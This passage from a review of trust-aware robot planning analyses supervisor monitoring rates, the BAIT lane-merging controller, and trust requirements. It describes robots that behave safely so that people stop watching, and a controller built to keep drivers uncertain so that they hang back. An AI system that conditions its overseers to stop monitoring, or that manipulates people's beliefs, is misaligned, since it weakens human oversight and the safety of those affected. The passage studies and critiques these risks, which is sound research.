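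They asked how often such a supervisor has to watch to keep the robot to the safe plan. Including planning, the safe plan costs the robot 17.80. The single tray costs 13.54 if nobody is watching and 26.54 if the supervisor sees it and stops the robot. If the supervisor watches with probability p, the robot prefers the safe plan when

26.54p + 13.54(1 − p) > 17.80

which is true when p is above about 0.33. Watching a third of the time is enough, provided that the robot can't predict when.

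When 32 graduate students played the supervisor, 18 watched more than necessary at first, while nine watched too little, which led the robot to take the risky plan. With feedback, most moved towards the best monitoring rate over five trials. Sengupta and colleagues also warned that over repeated tasks, a robot might use safe but less efficient behaviour to prime people not to watch. The 2023 planner does roughly this, and its designers present it as a gain in efficiency.

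The supervisor loses nothing by looking away if the robot's map is correct, which Zahedi and colleagues explicitly assume. But if the map wrongly shows a corridor as clear, the supervisor has stopped watching just as the robot has started taking routes they would have questioned.

The researchers suggest that a robot that is uncertain about its map should add a large penalty for failing unobserved, so that even slight uncertainty would affect its choice. If the penalty were 300 units, saving 9 units on a route would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 3%. This protects people only from errors the robot considers possible, because a robot that is confidently wrong would assign the failure zero probability and carry on.

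If the robot can communicate, correcting the supervisor's map is a better option. The planner's framework already allows this, because an expected plan can be an efficient plan plus an explanation that makes it look sensible, such as "the main corridor is blocked". The experiment didn't include explanations, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a robot that explains a surprising route as much as one that takes the route they expected.

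### Treating the task as a limit

The trust rewards from 2021 and 2023 let the robot trade task reward for trust. A designer may want to rule out some trades, since no amount of trust makes up for a collision. BAIT, a lane-merging controller by Mun and colleagues, first discards plans it predicts will do badly at the task, then chooses among the rest by their effect on the other driver.

At each step, the controller generates 100 possible action sequences, each five steps long, and predicts how the other driver would respond. It estimates each sequence's task cost, which covers collisions and the merge. If the mean cost plus one standard deviation is above a set limit, the controller adds a penalty of a billion points, which in practice rules the sequence out.

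For the remaining sequences, the controller predicts φ, the driver's belief about whether the car will give way. A φ of 0 means that the driver sees the car as assertive, and a φ of 1 means that they expect it to yield. The uncertainty in that belief is its entropy, H, which is 0 when the driver is sure and 1 when φ = 0.5. The two costs are

- trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²
- influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

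and the controller minimises β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost. The switching version, which the experiments call adaptive, sets β to either 0 or 1 before each merge.

| Driver's belief that the car will yield | Trust cost | Influence cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

By this measure, a car that almost certainly will push in is nearly as trustworthy as one that almost certainly won't. The formula rewards predictability, but trust as Lee and See define it also requires believing that the car will help. The influence cost has the opposite aim of keeping the driver uncertain about what the car will do, so that the driver hangs back. This gives the car the kind of incentive to influence people that a designer would normally want an audit to catch, but here that influence is the stated purpose.

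The task limit also protects less than it seems to, because it applies to only one short plan at a time. The car with β = 0 obeyed the limit throughout, but simulated drivers still learned that it would give way. They advanced 28% further along the lane than drivers who faced the unpredictable car, often blocking the merge. The results got worse from one encounter to the next even though each plan was acceptable. If all 100 sequences break the limit, they carry the same penalty, so the formula chooses between them by their effect on the driver's beliefs. A real car would need a fallback for this case, such as braking.

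In the user study, each of the 30 drivers went through 20 merges with every controller, in a balanced order, and rated comfort and tension as well as trust from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Always predictable | Switching | Always unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt comfortable driving alongside" it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It made me tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| I trusted it to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |

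Drivers trusted the switching car significantly more than the unpredictable one (p = 0.0128, against a corrected threshold of 0.0167), so switching did recover some trust, with little or no apparent harm to the merge. But the switching car's median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale, and drivers were as tense with it as with the unpredictable car, so it is more accurate to describe switching as reducing the loss of trust than as earning trust.

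The switching controller also ran on a small electric vehicle, which successfully merged in front of a human-driven one in ten encounters. The human driver consistently yielded. This shows that the controller is fast enough for a real vehicle, but the trial did not measure trust.

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, make trust a requirement. In their example, a self-driving car must visit three junctions in order, never let the driver's trust fall below 2 on a seven-point scale, and reach the last junction with at least an even chance that trust is 6 or higher. The car picks the route most likely to meet all these conditions. They tested the approach with 21 people in a driving simulator.

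A requirement like this has an advantage over a bonus, because the car gains nothing from trust beyond the level the task needs. But the car can still meet the requirement in ways that have little to do with being trustworthy, such as choosing roads without obstacles until the driver relaxes. The designer also has to write the condition carefully. As printed, the formula for "trust is too low" holds only if the probability of the lowest trust level is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the car could never violate the requirement.

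### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the designer has to know | What it guarantees | When to prefer it to a trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn and adopt the person's values | How trust and values combine to produce choices, and a reasonable starting guess | Little reason to mislead a person who follows the disuse model, once the values match | People want different things, and the difference changes the advice |
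| Expected plans first | The person's map as well as the robot's, and how often people watch at each level of trust | The lowest expected cost, if the robot's map and its model of the person are right | Distrust comes from surprise, and explaining is impractical |
| Limit on task cost | How people react from moment to moment, and how much risk is acceptable | No plan that the model predicts to be too risky, as long as a safer one is available | Some failures are unacceptable at any price |
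| Requirement on trust | How hidden trust changes, and what level the task needs | The best available chance of meeting the requirement, according to the model | The task needs a certain level of trust at a certain moment |

The potential-based trust reward needs a model of how trust changes and how the person acts on it, but it bounds the task reward lost over a whole mission, which none of the methods in the table does. All of these guarantees depend on the model of the person being right. None of the experiments with people in this section included a robot with a trust bonus, so there is no direct evidence on which approach earns more trust.

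Designers should therefore start from the reason people distrust the robot. If searchers complain that it is reckless or overcautious, designers should look at the weights before adding anything. If they complain that it does strange things, the robot should explain its actions or start with behaviour they recognise. Designers can also combine these remedies with a bonus. For example, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can supply the weights for a bonus that scales with the stakes.

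None of the four methods requires the robot to be honest. A designer worried mainly about lying could borrow the idea of a hard limit and apply it to the advice, so that the robot may recommend only what its scan and the person's weights support. There would be no bonus to tune. With a contrarian partner who starts at a trust of 0.33, the robot would lose the same 110 points per mission that an honest robot lost in the 2021 simulation. With a disuse partner, it would lose almost none.
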